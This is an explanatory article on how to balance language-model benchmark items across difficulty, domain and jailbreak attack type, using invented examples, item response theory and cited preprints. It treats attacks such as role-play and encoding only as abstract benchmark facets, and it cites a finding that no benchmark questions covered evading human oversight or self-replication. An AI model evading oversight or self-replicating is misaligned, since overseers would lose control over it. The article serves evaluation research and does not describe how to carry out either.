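# Balancing benchmark items across difficulty, domain and attack type

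## What balance means in a benchmark

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions, tasks or prompts and a rule for scoring what a model does with them. Each one that gets its own score is called an item. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) divides an evaluation into selecting items, scoring the model on each, and aggregating the scores. If every item scores 1 or 0 and the aggregate is a plain average, the result is accuracy, the share of items the model got right. Developers usually also sort the items into groups and publish an average for each, which readers use to decide where a model is strong or weak. Balance describes how the items are distributed across these groups.

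A facet is a property that developers use to sort items, such as difficulty or domain. Domain means the subject of a question or the kind of harm in a request. Safety tests often have a further facet, attack type. An item in these tests starts from a base request, which is a harmful request that the model should refuse. An attack, often called a jailbreak, then transforms the request in a way that may get the model to comply. A category is the set of items that share one value of a facet, such as all physics items. A cell combines categories from different facets, such as hard physics items.

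### A small invented benchmark

Suppose a safety benchmark has 80 items, each combining a base request with one of two attacks, role-play or encoding. The base requests come from two domains, fraud and privacy. Half of them are easy, meaning that nearly every model responds safely when the request arrives without an attack. The other half are hard, meaning that many models respond unsafely even without one.

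Two domains, two difficulty levels and two attacks make eight cells. The table shows three ways to fill them, with the number of easy items before the slash and the number of hard items after it.

| Domain and attack | Even layout | Tilted layout | Split layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, role-play | 10 / 10 | 15 / 5 | 30 / 10 |
| Fraud, encoding | 10 / 10 | 15 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| Privacy, role-play | 10 / 10 | 5 / 15 | 0 / 0 |
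| Privacy, encoding | 10 / 10 | 5 / 15 | 10 / 30 |

Each of the three layouts is split evenly by domain (40 fraud items and 40 privacy items), attack type (40 role-play and 40 encoding) and difficulty (40 easy and 40 hard), so a developer could truthfully call any of them balanced.

### Equal numbers, crossed facets, equal difficulty

Balance most often means an equal number of items in each category, which is also the easiest kind to arrange. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, matched the number of tasks across physics, chemistry, finance and consulting and made no other specific intervention in the collected data. Equal numbers keep a large category from dominating the overall average, but they don't determine which items each category contains.

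Crossing is a separate property of a design. In its statistics handbook, NIST, the American standards institute, calls two factors crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other. A factor is nested within another if its levels are different for every level of the other. A Penn State statistics course illustrates both with a study of processing times at three manufacturers. Every manufacturer can use the same three assembly orders, so manufacturer and order are crossed. Each manufacturer also has two sites, but site 1 of one manufacturer is a different place from site 1 of the next, so sites are nested within manufacturers. Site 1 therefore has no effect common to all manufacturers, and the course's statistical model has no term for one.

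Some nesting in a benchmark is harmless, such as optics occurring only within physics. Nesting is a problem when the two facets could have been crossed, as with domain and attack in the split layout, where role-play occurs only with fraud and encoding only with privacy. If a model responds safely to 80% of the fraud items and 60% of the privacy items, it also responds safely to 80% of the role-play items and 60% of the encoding items, because they are the same items. The 20-point difference could be due to the domain or the attack, and we can't determine which from these scores.

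The even and tilted layouts avoid that problem, and at least one large benchmark follows the same principle. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the industry consortium MLCommons, treats the kind of harm and the kind of attack as separate dimensions. One attack mechanism can target all the harms, and several can test the same harm.

Crossing domain with attack doesn't stop difficulty from varying between domains, and this is the flaw in the tilted layout. Suppose a model responds safely to 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones, regardless of domain or attack. In the even layout, it scores 70% on both fraud and privacy. In the tilted layout, it responds safely to 27 of the 30 easy fraud items and 5 of the 10 hard ones, for a score of 80%, but to only 9 of the 10 easy privacy items and 15 of the 30 hard ones, for a score of 60%. The gap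 comes entirely from the mix of difficulty, since the model is equally safe in both domains at each difficulty level. This is called confounding, where a difference that readers attribute to one property (here, domain) comes wholly or partly from another (difficulty) that varies with it. Preventing it requires the same spread of difficulty in every category, which is the third thing people call balance.

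Real benchmarks can also have equal numbers of items in each category but unequal difficulty. Maple and colleagues used the same procedure to choose 24 base requests for each of eleven categories of harm. They screened candidates on 12 models, kept those that had drawn at least two unsafe responses, ranked these by how many models had responded safely, and had two reviewers choose from the top 75. They then put the chosen requests to eight models with no attack applied. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 1.56% (3 of 192) for violent crimes to 20.31% (39 of 192) for sexual content. Part of this thirteenfold difference may come from the automated judge, since Maple and colleagues report that it has a high error rate and warn that its errors may vary between harms, but the judge alone probably doesn't account for all of it.

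Few developers check the spread of difficulty directly. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026), a preprint on scientific reasoning tasks in five domains, includes such a check. It grades each task by the number of quantities supplied, the number of hidden quantities a model must recover, and the complexity of the equations connecting them, then sorts the tasks into five tiers from trivial to very hard. A Kruskal–Wallis test, a rank-based test for differences between several groups, found no significant difference in difficulty between the domains (p = 0.44). The test could easily have missed a real difference, though, because some of the groups are small. Biology, for instance, has only 12 tasks, eight of them moderate. The tiers also describe how the tasks are built, which may not match how often models fail them.

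NIST defines a design as balanced when all cells have the same number of observations. Whether this covers all three kinds of balance depends on which facets define the cells. If difficulty is one of them, only the even layout meets the definition. If the developer counts only by domain and attack type, the tilted layout also meets it, with 20 items in each of four cells.

### What a score is meant to speak for

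Equal shares are not automatically the right shares. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, a preprint (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), describes a benchmark as a distribution in which each of the n items places a weight of 1/n at its own level of difficulty. The score is the model's performance averaged with those weights, so changing the mix of items can change the score even if the model performs the same at every level. The target distribution is the mix of items that the score is meant to represent, such as the requests a deployed system will receive. A model that responds safely to 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones scores 70% if the benchmark has equal numbers of each. If four in five of the harmful requests it receives in use are easy, the figure for that use is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82%.

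Safety benchmarks usually report failures instead of successes. The attack success rate is the share of base requests for which a person or, more often, an automated judge decides that the attack succeeded, under a stated rule for the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a preprint on when such rates can be compared, point out that the name is misleading because the rate counts the goals an attacker achieves, not the attacks that work. The definition therefore has to include the rule for attempts. If a request draws an unsafe response once in a hundred tries on average, it has a 1% chance of being recorded as a success when the evaluator allows one try and about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) when the evaluator allows 392.

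Maple and colleagues define the rate slightly differently, as the share of responses under attack that violate their standard. The two definitions agree when each base request gets one response. Under either definition, the rate should be reported with the baseline rate, the share of base requests that get an unsafe response without an attack. Across all models and harms, Maple and colleagues found that 11.08% of responses were unsafe at baseline and 18.65% were unsafe under attack. Without the baseline figure, a reader would attribute to the attacks many unsafe responses that the models give anyway.

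### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Two levels of difficulty are crude, since two items labeled "hard" may differ greatly in how hard they are. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human tests, replaces the labels with numbers. It uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers, here language models, at the same time.

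Sun and colleagues use its simplest member, the one-parameter logistic model. Write θ for a model's ability and b for an item's difficulty. The probability of success is the logistic function of the difference between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model has ability 1.5 and an item has difficulty 0.5, the difference is 1, and the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has an even chance of success.

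The unit of this scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A 73% chance of success means odds of 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, the difference the calculation started from. The same step in logits can change the chance of success by different amounts. Going from 0 to 1 logit raises it from 50% to 73%, while going from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

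The one-parameter model assumes that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Real items do not, and the two-parameter model that Hofmann and colleagues use gives each item a second number, its discrimination a:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a = 1, this reduces to the one-parameter formula. The table shows how other values of a change the result for a stronger model one unit above an item's difficulty and a weaker model one unit below it.

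| Discrimination a | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 24 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 76 |

An item with low discrimination distinguishes poorly between models, sometimes because the item itself is flawed. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of their low-discrimination items had wrong labels. Even a very weak model sometimes guesses the right answer to a multiple-choice question, so researchers can add another parameter to account for guessing.

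The difficulties are estimated from the answers of whichever models the researchers tested, but they allow categories to be compared on one scale. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), a preprint, fits the two-parameter model to part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The median difficulty is about 0.10 for both humanities and social science and computer science and AI, and 1.65 for engineering. If items have a discrimination of 1, a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly at a difficulty of 0.10 would have about an 18% chance at 1.65. Mean accuracies are closer together, at 19% for humanities and social science and 13% for engineering. Percentages near the bottom of their range compress differences that logits spread out, although a median of difficulties and a mean of accuracies would not match exactly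 anyway.

### The comparisons that readers draw

Suppose model A responds safely to 80% of the fraud items and 60% of the privacy items in the invented benchmark, and model B to 74% and 62%. With 40 items in each domain, A averages 70% and B 68%.

The headline comparison is between two models' overall scores, such as model A leading model B by two points. This is the safest of the readings because both models were tested on the same items. But if A's advantage lies mostly in easy items or mostly in hard ones, a different mix of difficulty can increase, shrink or reverse the lead.

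Differences in difficulty can also mislead readers who compare a single model's scores across categories. The scores come from different items, and in the tilted layout, difficulty alone would make A appear weaker on privacy than on fraud. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), a preprint with items on teaching, diet and caregiving, reports that the log-odds of a correct answer were 1.03 higher in caregiving than in teaching, so the odds were about 2.8 times as high. The researchers say this is consistent with easier items in caregiving, and they caution that scores are not directly comparable across domains.

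The last comparison is between two models' profiles, or their patterns of strengths across domains. A scores 20 points lower on privacy than on fraud and B scores 12 points lower, so B looks relatively stronger on privacy, even though it leads there by only two points. This is a difference between differences, and its size can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or logits. The same preprint tested for such differences by allowing each model its own relative strengths in each domain. The fit improved by far more than chance would explain (a chi-squared statistic of 1,609 on 14 degrees of freedom), so the models did differ in profile on those items. It is harder to establish whether they differ in their knowledge of the domains or only in how they handle the particular items that represent them.

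## How unequal difficulty distorts comparisons

Unequal difficulty does fairly little to distort comparisons of models' overall scores, because the models normally all answer the same items, and a hard physics item tends to be hard for all of them. This reasoning doesn't apply when a reader compares one model's scores in two domains, because those scores come from different items. It also fails for profiles, although it seems convincing there.

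### A false specialization

Suppose model A answers 90% of easy items and 30% of hard items correctly, and model B answers 80% and 45%. Each model's rates are the same in law and physics, so neither has a special strength in either domain. But 80% of the law items are easy, compared with 20% of the physics items.

| Items | Model A | Model B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | A by 10 |
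| Hard | 30% | 45% | B by 15 |
| Law (80% easy) | 78% | 73% | A by 5 |
| Physics (20% easy) | 42% | 52% | B by 10 |

A's law score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30, or 78%, and the other three domain scores are calculated the same way. A reader who saw only the last two rows would conclude that A specializes in law and B in physics, and a law firm might choose A for that reason. But if only 20% of the firm's own questions were easy, A would answer 42% of them correctly and B 52%, so A would be the worse model for the firm's work.

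Which model leads overall also depends on the mix of law and physics items. If the benchmark has equal numbers of each, B leads by 62.5% to 60%. If it has four law items for every physics item, A leads by 70.8% to 68.8%. If w is the share of easy items in the whole benchmark, A's lead in percentage points is 10w − 15(1 − w), which is positive only when w is above 0.6.

Sun and colleagues prove that a benchmark will rank two models correctly for the target distribution if the true gap between them is large enough. The gap needed for this guarantee is larger when the benchmark's mix of difficulty is further from the target mix, and when the gap between the models changes more sharply with difficulty.

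Developers often don't choose the mix of items deliberately. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, has far more items in some subjects than in others. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), a preprint, calculates the share of 4,272 models that answered each MMLU item correctly and finds that the spread of these shares also varies widely between subjects. A plain total favors models that do well in the subjects with more items, but any particular set of alternative weights is hard to justify. These subjects can also dominate a single IRT ability estimate fitted to all the items.

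In the preprint *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested how often the mix of items decides which model wins on five benchmarks. They divided the models into two halves that had no developer in common. They used one half to look for items on which no family of models did unexpectedly well or badly, then scored the other half on those items alone. The Kendall's tau correlation between the new and original rankings was 0.900 to 0.948, which means that about 95% to 97% of pairs of models kept their order, ignoring ties.

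Near ties are the pairs sensitive to such changes, and Zheng and Yang recommend that anyone reporting a lead of less than one point also show that it survives a change of items. Any shorter test would reorder some pairs, so they used random subsets of the same length as a baseline. One of the five benchmarks showed no reliable excess over that baseline. Their weights also kept the full benchmark's shares of easy and hard items. Changing those shares, as in the law and physics example, could reorder more pairs than they found.

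A and B trade places because each is better at a different level of difficulty. An IRT model with a single ability can't produce this pattern, since the abler language model would then have the better chance on every item, but real language models do depart from that assumption. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, a preprint by Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), analyzes 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and reports that models with similar accuracy can succeed on different items. Some of the difference has little to do with reasoning. Models can do better or worse on items that have a particular correct answer, and the preprint estimates how much this tendency raises or lowers each model's score.

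### The relation to Simpson's paradox

Reversals like this resemble Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in several groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Suppose model C answers 90% of easy items and 40% of hard items correctly, while model D answers 85% and 35%. C is better at both levels. But if C takes a test with 20 easy and 80 hard items, and D takes one with 80 easy and 20 hard items, C scores 50% and D scores 75%, because D's test is much easier.

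This reversal can't happen if C and D take the same test and the score is plain accuracy. Each level of difficulty then has the same weight for both models, so if C leads at every level, it also leads overall. The argument about shared items is right in this case, since a different mix of levels can change the size of C's lead but can't put D ahead. The law and physics example is not a true Simpson's paradox, because A leads on easy items and B on hard ones, which leaves no common trend for the total to reverse.

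Whether testing every model on the same items prevents a Simpson's reversal depends on how the benchmark computes its scores. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares scoring formulas to study how developers train models, but its algebra also applies to benchmarks. Accuracy divides the number of correct answers by the number of items, which is the same for every model. Precision divides the number of correct positive answers by the total number of positive answers, which differs between models. In fraud detection, for example, it is the share of flagged messages that really were fraud. If one model flags mostly easy cases and another flags mostly hard ones, a full Simpson's reversal is possible even though both saw the same messages. An evaluator can cause the same problem with accuracy by dropping the items on which a model refused or ran out of time.

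### One model in two domains

Comparing one model's scores in two domains can produce a true Simpson's paradox, because each domain has its own mix of difficulty. Suppose a model answers 85% of easy law items and 25% of hard ones correctly, and 90% and 35% of the corresponding physics items. It is better at physics at both levels. But if 80% of the law items and 20% of the physics items are easy, as in the earlier example, it scores 73% in law and 46% in physics, so it appears 27 points worse at physics.

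One partial check is to see whether other models show the same pattern. *ListQA* (2026), a preprint, tests models on factual questions whose answers are lists, in eight topic categories. Travel was the easiest category for every model and lifestyle the hardest. Overall scores differed between models, but each model's scores varied across categories in nearly the same way. *ListQA* attributes this pattern to the dataset rather than to a weakness of any particular model. The shared pattern is a good reason not to call lifestyle one model's weak spot, but it leaves open whether the lifestyle questions happen to be hard or whether current models, which learn from much the same text, all know less about lifestyle. Difficulty estimated from the models' own answers would be high in either case.

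*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), another preprint, reports a similar gap between languages. It tests whether models change their answers when a prompt attributes a wrong answer to some source, using English items from MMLU-Pro and Indian-language items from IndicMMLU-Pro. On prompts without such cues, average accuracy across the models was 62% in English and 48% in the Indian languages. The two sets may also differ in subject, difficulty, answer options and translation quality, and the researchers do not attribute the 14-point gap to language. They say that isolating the effect of language would require a matched benchmark with the same items in translation.

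### Equal gaps in ability, unequal gaps in points

In a profile comparison, subtracting one model's score from the other's in each domain doesn't cancel out the difficulty, even though both models answer the same items. This is because, under the logistic formula, harder items don't lower every model's score by the same number of points.

In this example, a stronger model has an ability of 1 logit and a weaker one has an ability of 0. Every item in the easy domain has a difficulty of −2, and every item in the hard domain has a difficulty of 0.5. The stronger model is 3 logits above the easy items, which gives it a 95.26% chance of success on each, and the weaker model is 2 logits above them. The last row of the table adds a third domain that is too hard for both models.

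| Item difficulty | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95.26% | 88.08% | 7.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 62.25% | 37.75% | 24.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.74% | 1.80% | 2.9 | 1 |

The same gap in ability produced every row, but in percentage points the stronger model leads slightly in the easy domain and by a wide margin in the hard one. Statisticians would call this an interaction between model and domain, meaning that one model's advantage over the other depends on the domain. The interaction disappears when the scores are converted to logits.

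This happens because the logistic curve is steepest at 50% and flattens toward both ends. Scores can't go above 100%, so strong models bunch together at the top, which is called a ceiling effect. Weak models bunch together at the bottom, at zero or at the score guessing would earn. A one-logit difference in ability can produce a gap of at most 24.5 points, which occurs when the difficulty is halfway between the two abilities, as 0.5 is here.

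Strong models score close to the maximum on many benchmarks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), a preprint examining 11 benchmarks, found that the highest item difficulties rarely exceed 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 have abilities well above 3.0. Under the one-parameter formula, a model with an ability of 3 would answer 88% of items at difficulty 1 correctly, and a model with an ability of 4 would answer 95%, a difference of only 7 points even on the hardest items. These figures are rough because the preprint fits a more complicated statistical model that also allows for guessing.

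*GIM* (2026), a preprint, introduces a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking. Models' profiles on this benchmark were nearly flat in logits. Its reasoning categories are at the hard end of the scale and its instruction-following categories at the easy end, but a model's ability in any one category was typically within a few tenths of a logit of its overall ability, and the overall ranking held in most categories. The researchers attribute this to the way a typical task draws on several skills at once. Benchmarks with more specialized items may well have less flat profiles.

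Readers can convert a published percentage p into logits by taking ln(p / (1 − p)), but this recovers the true ability gap only in simple cases. On multiple-choice items with four options, guessing would raise the scores in the last row of the table to about 28.6% and 26.3%. These scores are only 0.11 logits apart, although the models differ by 1 logit in ability. The conversion also fails when a category mixes easy and hard items, because the logit of an average is not the average of the logits. In both cases, the evaluator has to estimate ability from the answers to individual items.

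### Interactions that depend on the scale

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes an imaginary memory experiment in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two different conditions. The share of correct answers falls more steeply in one condition, and a researcher concludes that forgetting is faster there. But the share of correct answers is only an indirect sign of how much information is stored in memory, which is what the researcher wants to know. Loftus drew four possible rising curves relating the two. With two of the curves, stored information also declines faster in that condition. With the third it declines equally in both conditions, and with the fourth it declines faster in the other condition.

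The comparison between the stronger and weaker models from the table also depends on the scale. In points, the stronger model's advantage is greater in the hard domain, and in logits it is equal in both. A safety team might instead compare the ratio of failure rates, which makes the advantage greater in the easy domain. There the weaker model fails on 11.92% of items and the stronger one on 4.74%, so the weaker model is 2.5 times as likely to fail, compared with about 1.6 times in the hard domain.

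Which of these scales to use depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how many more of its customers' questions a model would answer correctly should look at points, because each point is one more correct answer per hundred. Loftus's warning applies when someone uses the percentages to infer something else, such as which domain a model is better at, which is how most people read a profile.

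Equal gaps in percentage points can mislead too. If one model leads another by 95% to 85% in one domain and by 55% to 45% in another, its lead is 10 points in both. In logits, the leads are 1.21 and 0.40, so the first is three times the second. For this reason, Loftus warned researchers against interpreting the absence of an interaction when both factors affect the scores.

One kind of interaction, which Loftus called a crossover, survives every change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. In a crossover, that order reverses from one condition to another. The law and physics pattern is a crossover, and converting it to logits won't remove it because 78% stays above 73% and 52% stays above 42%. Yet domain had no effect in that example. Rescaling corrects only distortions that come from the scale, and the false specialization came from the different mixes of difficulty. A developer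 can expose the false specialization by comparing the models separately on easy and hard items.

Scores can also cross by chance. Loftus noted that sample averages may cross when the true averages don't. In a domain with 40 items, a lead of 5 points is only two answers. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) provides a statistical test for interactions that a change of scale could remove.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, argue that the ceilings and floors researchers usually learn about are only symptoms of a more general problem. One of their examples, which they credit to Loftus, is a trip of 100 km. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. No ceiling is involved, but the same increase in speed saves different amounts of time because time is not proportional to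 speed. From a questionnaire, the citation record of Loftus's paper, and reviews of textbooks and journal articles, they concluded that experimental psychologists were still largely unaware of the issue 33 years after that paper. The issue matters for benchmarks in particular because most items score either 1 or 0, and Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list outcomes with only two values among the cases in which an interaction can appear or disappear with the choice of scale.

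### Categories that separate models unequally

Loren and Jean Chapman, two psychologists who studied schizophrenia, described a related problem in test design. Patients with schizophrenia tend to do worse than other people on almost every kind of task, so researchers looked for tasks on which they did especially badly. The Chapmans criticized this research in a book and an article in 1973, which they look back on in *This Week's Citation Classic* (Chapman and Chapman, 1984). They had shown that a general deficit can easily look like a specific one, because patients fall furthest behind on the tests with the highest reliability (the consistency of the scores) and the greatest variance. Other things being equal, those tests tend to consist of items of medium difficulty. The Chapmans report that a surprisingly large number of published findings were artifacts of this kind.

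Like the patients, a weaker language model can be behind by the same amount in ability everywhere and still look especially weak in the categories that separate models best. Difficulty is one reason, as the gaps of 7 and 24.5 points showed, and discrimination is another. Suppose the models again have abilities of 1 and 0, and every item in two domains has a difficulty of 0.5, but discrimination is 0.5 in one domain and 2 in the other.

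| Discrimination | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.2% | 43.8% | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 | 2 |

Converting these percentages to logits doesn't make the gaps equal, because discrimination multiplies the distance between ability and difficulty. The stronger model scores higher in the domain with high discrimination than in the other domain, and the weaker model does the reverse, although a single ability accounts for all four scores. This is consistent with Loftus's rule, which assumes that the same curve connects ability to the percentage in every condition, whereas here each domain has its own curve. A crossover between domains is therefore good evidence of different strengths only if the domains have similar discrimination as well as similar difficulty. Strauss (2001), in *Demonstrating specific cognitive deficits*,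 restates the Chapmans' point that a difference between groups that varies by task is ambiguous unless the tasks have comparable discriminating power.

Matching categories on difficulty alone may not make them comparable. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* found that item discrimination in Humanity's Last Exam varied between disciplines in a different pattern from difficulty.

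Chapman and Chapman (1973) advised researchers to match tests on reliability, score distribution, and the mean, variance and shape of the item difficulty distribution. The variance matters even when the means are equal. If half the items in a domain have a difficulty of −2 and half have a difficulty of 3, the mean is 0.5, the same as in the hard domain of the earlier example, and the two models again average 50% between them. But the stronger model scores 53.6% and the weaker one 46.4%, a gap of 7.2 points instead of 24.5, because most of the items are too easy or too hard to tell the models apart. A developer who checked only average accuracy would consider the two domains equally difficult.

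The Chapmans also recommended using only healthy subjects for the matching, so that the patients' results wouldn't influence it. Benchmark designers could similarly match categories using answers from models other than those being compared.

Later research on schizophrenia gives some idea of how large these effects are. *Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* compares facial emotion recognition tasks with face tasks that don't involve recognizing emotions. Scores were close to the ceiling in 23% of the emotion tasks and 39% of the others. Patients had a larger deficit on emotion tasks, by 0.22 standard deviations among tasks away from the ceiling but by only 0.06 among those close to it. This pattern is consistent with ceilings shrinking differences, but the effect only approached statistical significance. When the researchers treated difficulty as a continuous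 measure instead of sorting tasks into two groups, it had no significant effect on the size of the patients' deficits.

Unequal discrimination sometimes makes a specific deficit more convincing. *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction*, a study of patients in a first episode of schizophrenia, found a deficit on one test of mental control and relatively normal performance on another. The researchers then estimated each test's true score variance, the variation between people that remains after removing measurement error. For the most relevant trials, it was more than five times as large on the test where the patients did relatively well. If unequal discrimination had caused the difference between the tests, the larger deficit should have appeared on that test. The same reasoning applies when a language model falls furthest behind in the category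 that separates other models least, since unequal discrimination would have made its deficit there look smaller.

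## Deciding what to balance and in what proportions

Many of these distortions are easier to prevent than to correct, but that requires planning before anyone writes an item. Test developers in education plan an exam with a blueprint, a table that sets how many items go in each cell. The rows are usually topics, and the columns are often kinds of thinking from Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 scheme that runs from recalling facts to more demanding skills such as analysis. The table keeps exam writers from filling the exam with whatever is easiest to write. Computerized adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the answers so far, also need a rule called content balancing, because the most informative questions might all come from one topic. In a common version, the next question comes from the topic furthest below its planned share.

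Some benchmark developers have borrowed these methods. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* turns each of 600 scenarios into questions at four of Bloom's levels, 2,400 items in all. Every scenario appears at all four levels, so no level can look harder just because its scenarios are harder. But the models tested sometimes did relatively better on analysis and failed more often on recall. Bloom's levels describe human learning, and a developer who used them to rank difficulty for language models would sometimes get the order backwards.

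### From a claim to a table

A developer can draw up a blueprint in four steps: state the claim the score has to support, choose the facets, choose the target distribution, and fill the cells. Many developers neglect the first step. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a preprint, cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. Another preprint, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), lists decisions developers make when building a benchmark, including which capability to target, how to turn it into tasks, and which metric to use.

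How to balance a benchmark depends largely on the exact claim it is meant to support. A developer who wants to show that "model A is safer than model B on the requests that this bank's chatbot receives" needs a sample of those requests and has no reason to want equal numbers of each kind. Showing that "model A resists role-play better than encoding" requires comparable base requests under both attacks, ideally the same ones, but no data on how the model is used.

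Each new facet multiplies the number of cells, so a blueprint can hold only a few. A facet belongs in it if readers will compare scores across its categories, or if it affects success and could easily differ between the categories they compare. Developers can record other properties of each item without setting quotas, and check them later. For example, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) scored tasks on 16 "messiness" factors in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The factors included whether the task is novel and whether the environment changes while the model works. Among tasks that took people the same time, models did worse on the messier ones. If a benchmark's law tasks were messy and its physics tasks clean, matching the two domains on how long tasks take people would not make them comparable.

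A property can also be nearly constant across a whole benchmark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that developers favor clear-cut tasks because they need to grade success mechanically, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. Changing the proportions can't correct for this, because a category with no items contributes nothing at any weight.

### Equal shares, use or harm

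The simplest target gives every category the same weight. It needs no usage data, doesn't go out of date, and suits readers who care more about the scores in each category than the total. But a subject's weight then depends on how the developer divides the categories. For example, science makes up two thirds of the score in a benchmark that covers law, physics and chemistry. Splitting physics into optics and mechanics raises that share to three quarters, although nobody decided that science had become more important.

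The same difficulty arises with families of similar tasks. Weighting every task equally lets a large family of near-duplicates dominate, while weighting every family equally gives a task with no near-duplicates as much influence as a family of 16. Kwa and colleagues compromised by weighting each task by the inverse square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 then has a weight of 1/4, and the whole family has a weight of 4.

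Weighting by frequency in use gives a buyer the most directly useful number, the share of actual requests a model will handle well. But usage data are often private, and one company's mix of tasks may be nothing like another's. The mix can also depend on the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its coding agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. If researchers gave the agents equal numbers of the two, the average success rate would be 52%. If better agents then led researchers to hand over three coding tasks for every monitoring task, the average would fall to 38.5% with no change in either rate. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language news report, OpenAI warned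 that staff may have changed the tasks they delegate as models improved. A developer who weights by use therefore has to freeze the mix at some date before comparing models across time.

Weighting by frequency also leaves out rare events. If one request in 10,000 concerns weapons, a 2,000-item benchmark sampled in proportion to use will probably contain no such requests. Weighting by severity of harm addresses this. A natural version multiplies frequency by severity, so a category a thousand times rarer than another but a thousand times worse gets equal weight.

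There is a strong case for weighting safety tests by severity, because developers don't focus on risks in proportion to how severe they are. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a preprint, describes content validity as whether a test covers everything it is meant to measure or only the part that is easy to measure. It cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions to the capabilities named in the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), and none concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

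Severity weights are guesses, often spanning several powers of ten, and they can make a score depend on very few items. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items on common harms and 10 on a severe one, and a model fails 20% of the time on both. With equal weight per item, the standard error (the typical size of chance error) is 3.8 percentage points. If the severe category gets half the weight, the standard error rises to 6.6 points, nearly all of it from the 10 severe items. In an average, good behavior on minor harms can also offset failures on severe ones. Severity is therefore better used to decide which categories need more items and their own pass mark than to set weights in an average.

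The choice of target matters only when the weights are related to success. If the weights average 1 across the items, then

weighted score − plain score = covariance of weight and success

The covariance is positive when the model does better on the heavily weighted items, negative when it does worse, and zero when the two are unrelated. It seems to be close to zero for SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs. METR (2026) mentions OpenAI's observation that a job's payout did not correlate with a model's success rate, so weighting the jobs by payout should give much the same score as weighting them equally. A developer can compute the covariance for each plausible set of weights before arguing about which set is right.

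The number of items in a category also needn't match its weight. Zheng and Yang kept half the items in each cell of a benchmark and preserved the cell's total weight by giving each remaining item a weight of n/k, where n is the original number of items in the cell and k is the number kept. A developer can collect equal numbers of items per domain, which gives the domain scores similar precision, and then use the same arithmetic to weight the overall score by use.

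### Whether to equalize difficulty between domains

One reason to equalize difficulty across domains is that the false specialization of models A and B disappears once law and physics have the same mix of easy and hard items. Researchers have also argued formally for spreading items uniformly over difficulty.

Some domains really are harder in use, which is an objection to giving every domain the same mix of difficulty. Model A scored 78% in law and 42% in physics with the original mixes, and it would score 60% in both if half the items in each domain were easy. The 42% is the better guide to how often A will get a physics question wrong, provided the original mix reflects the questions people ask. To make half the physics items easy, the developer has to add easy questions that users rarely ask or remove hard ones that they do ask.

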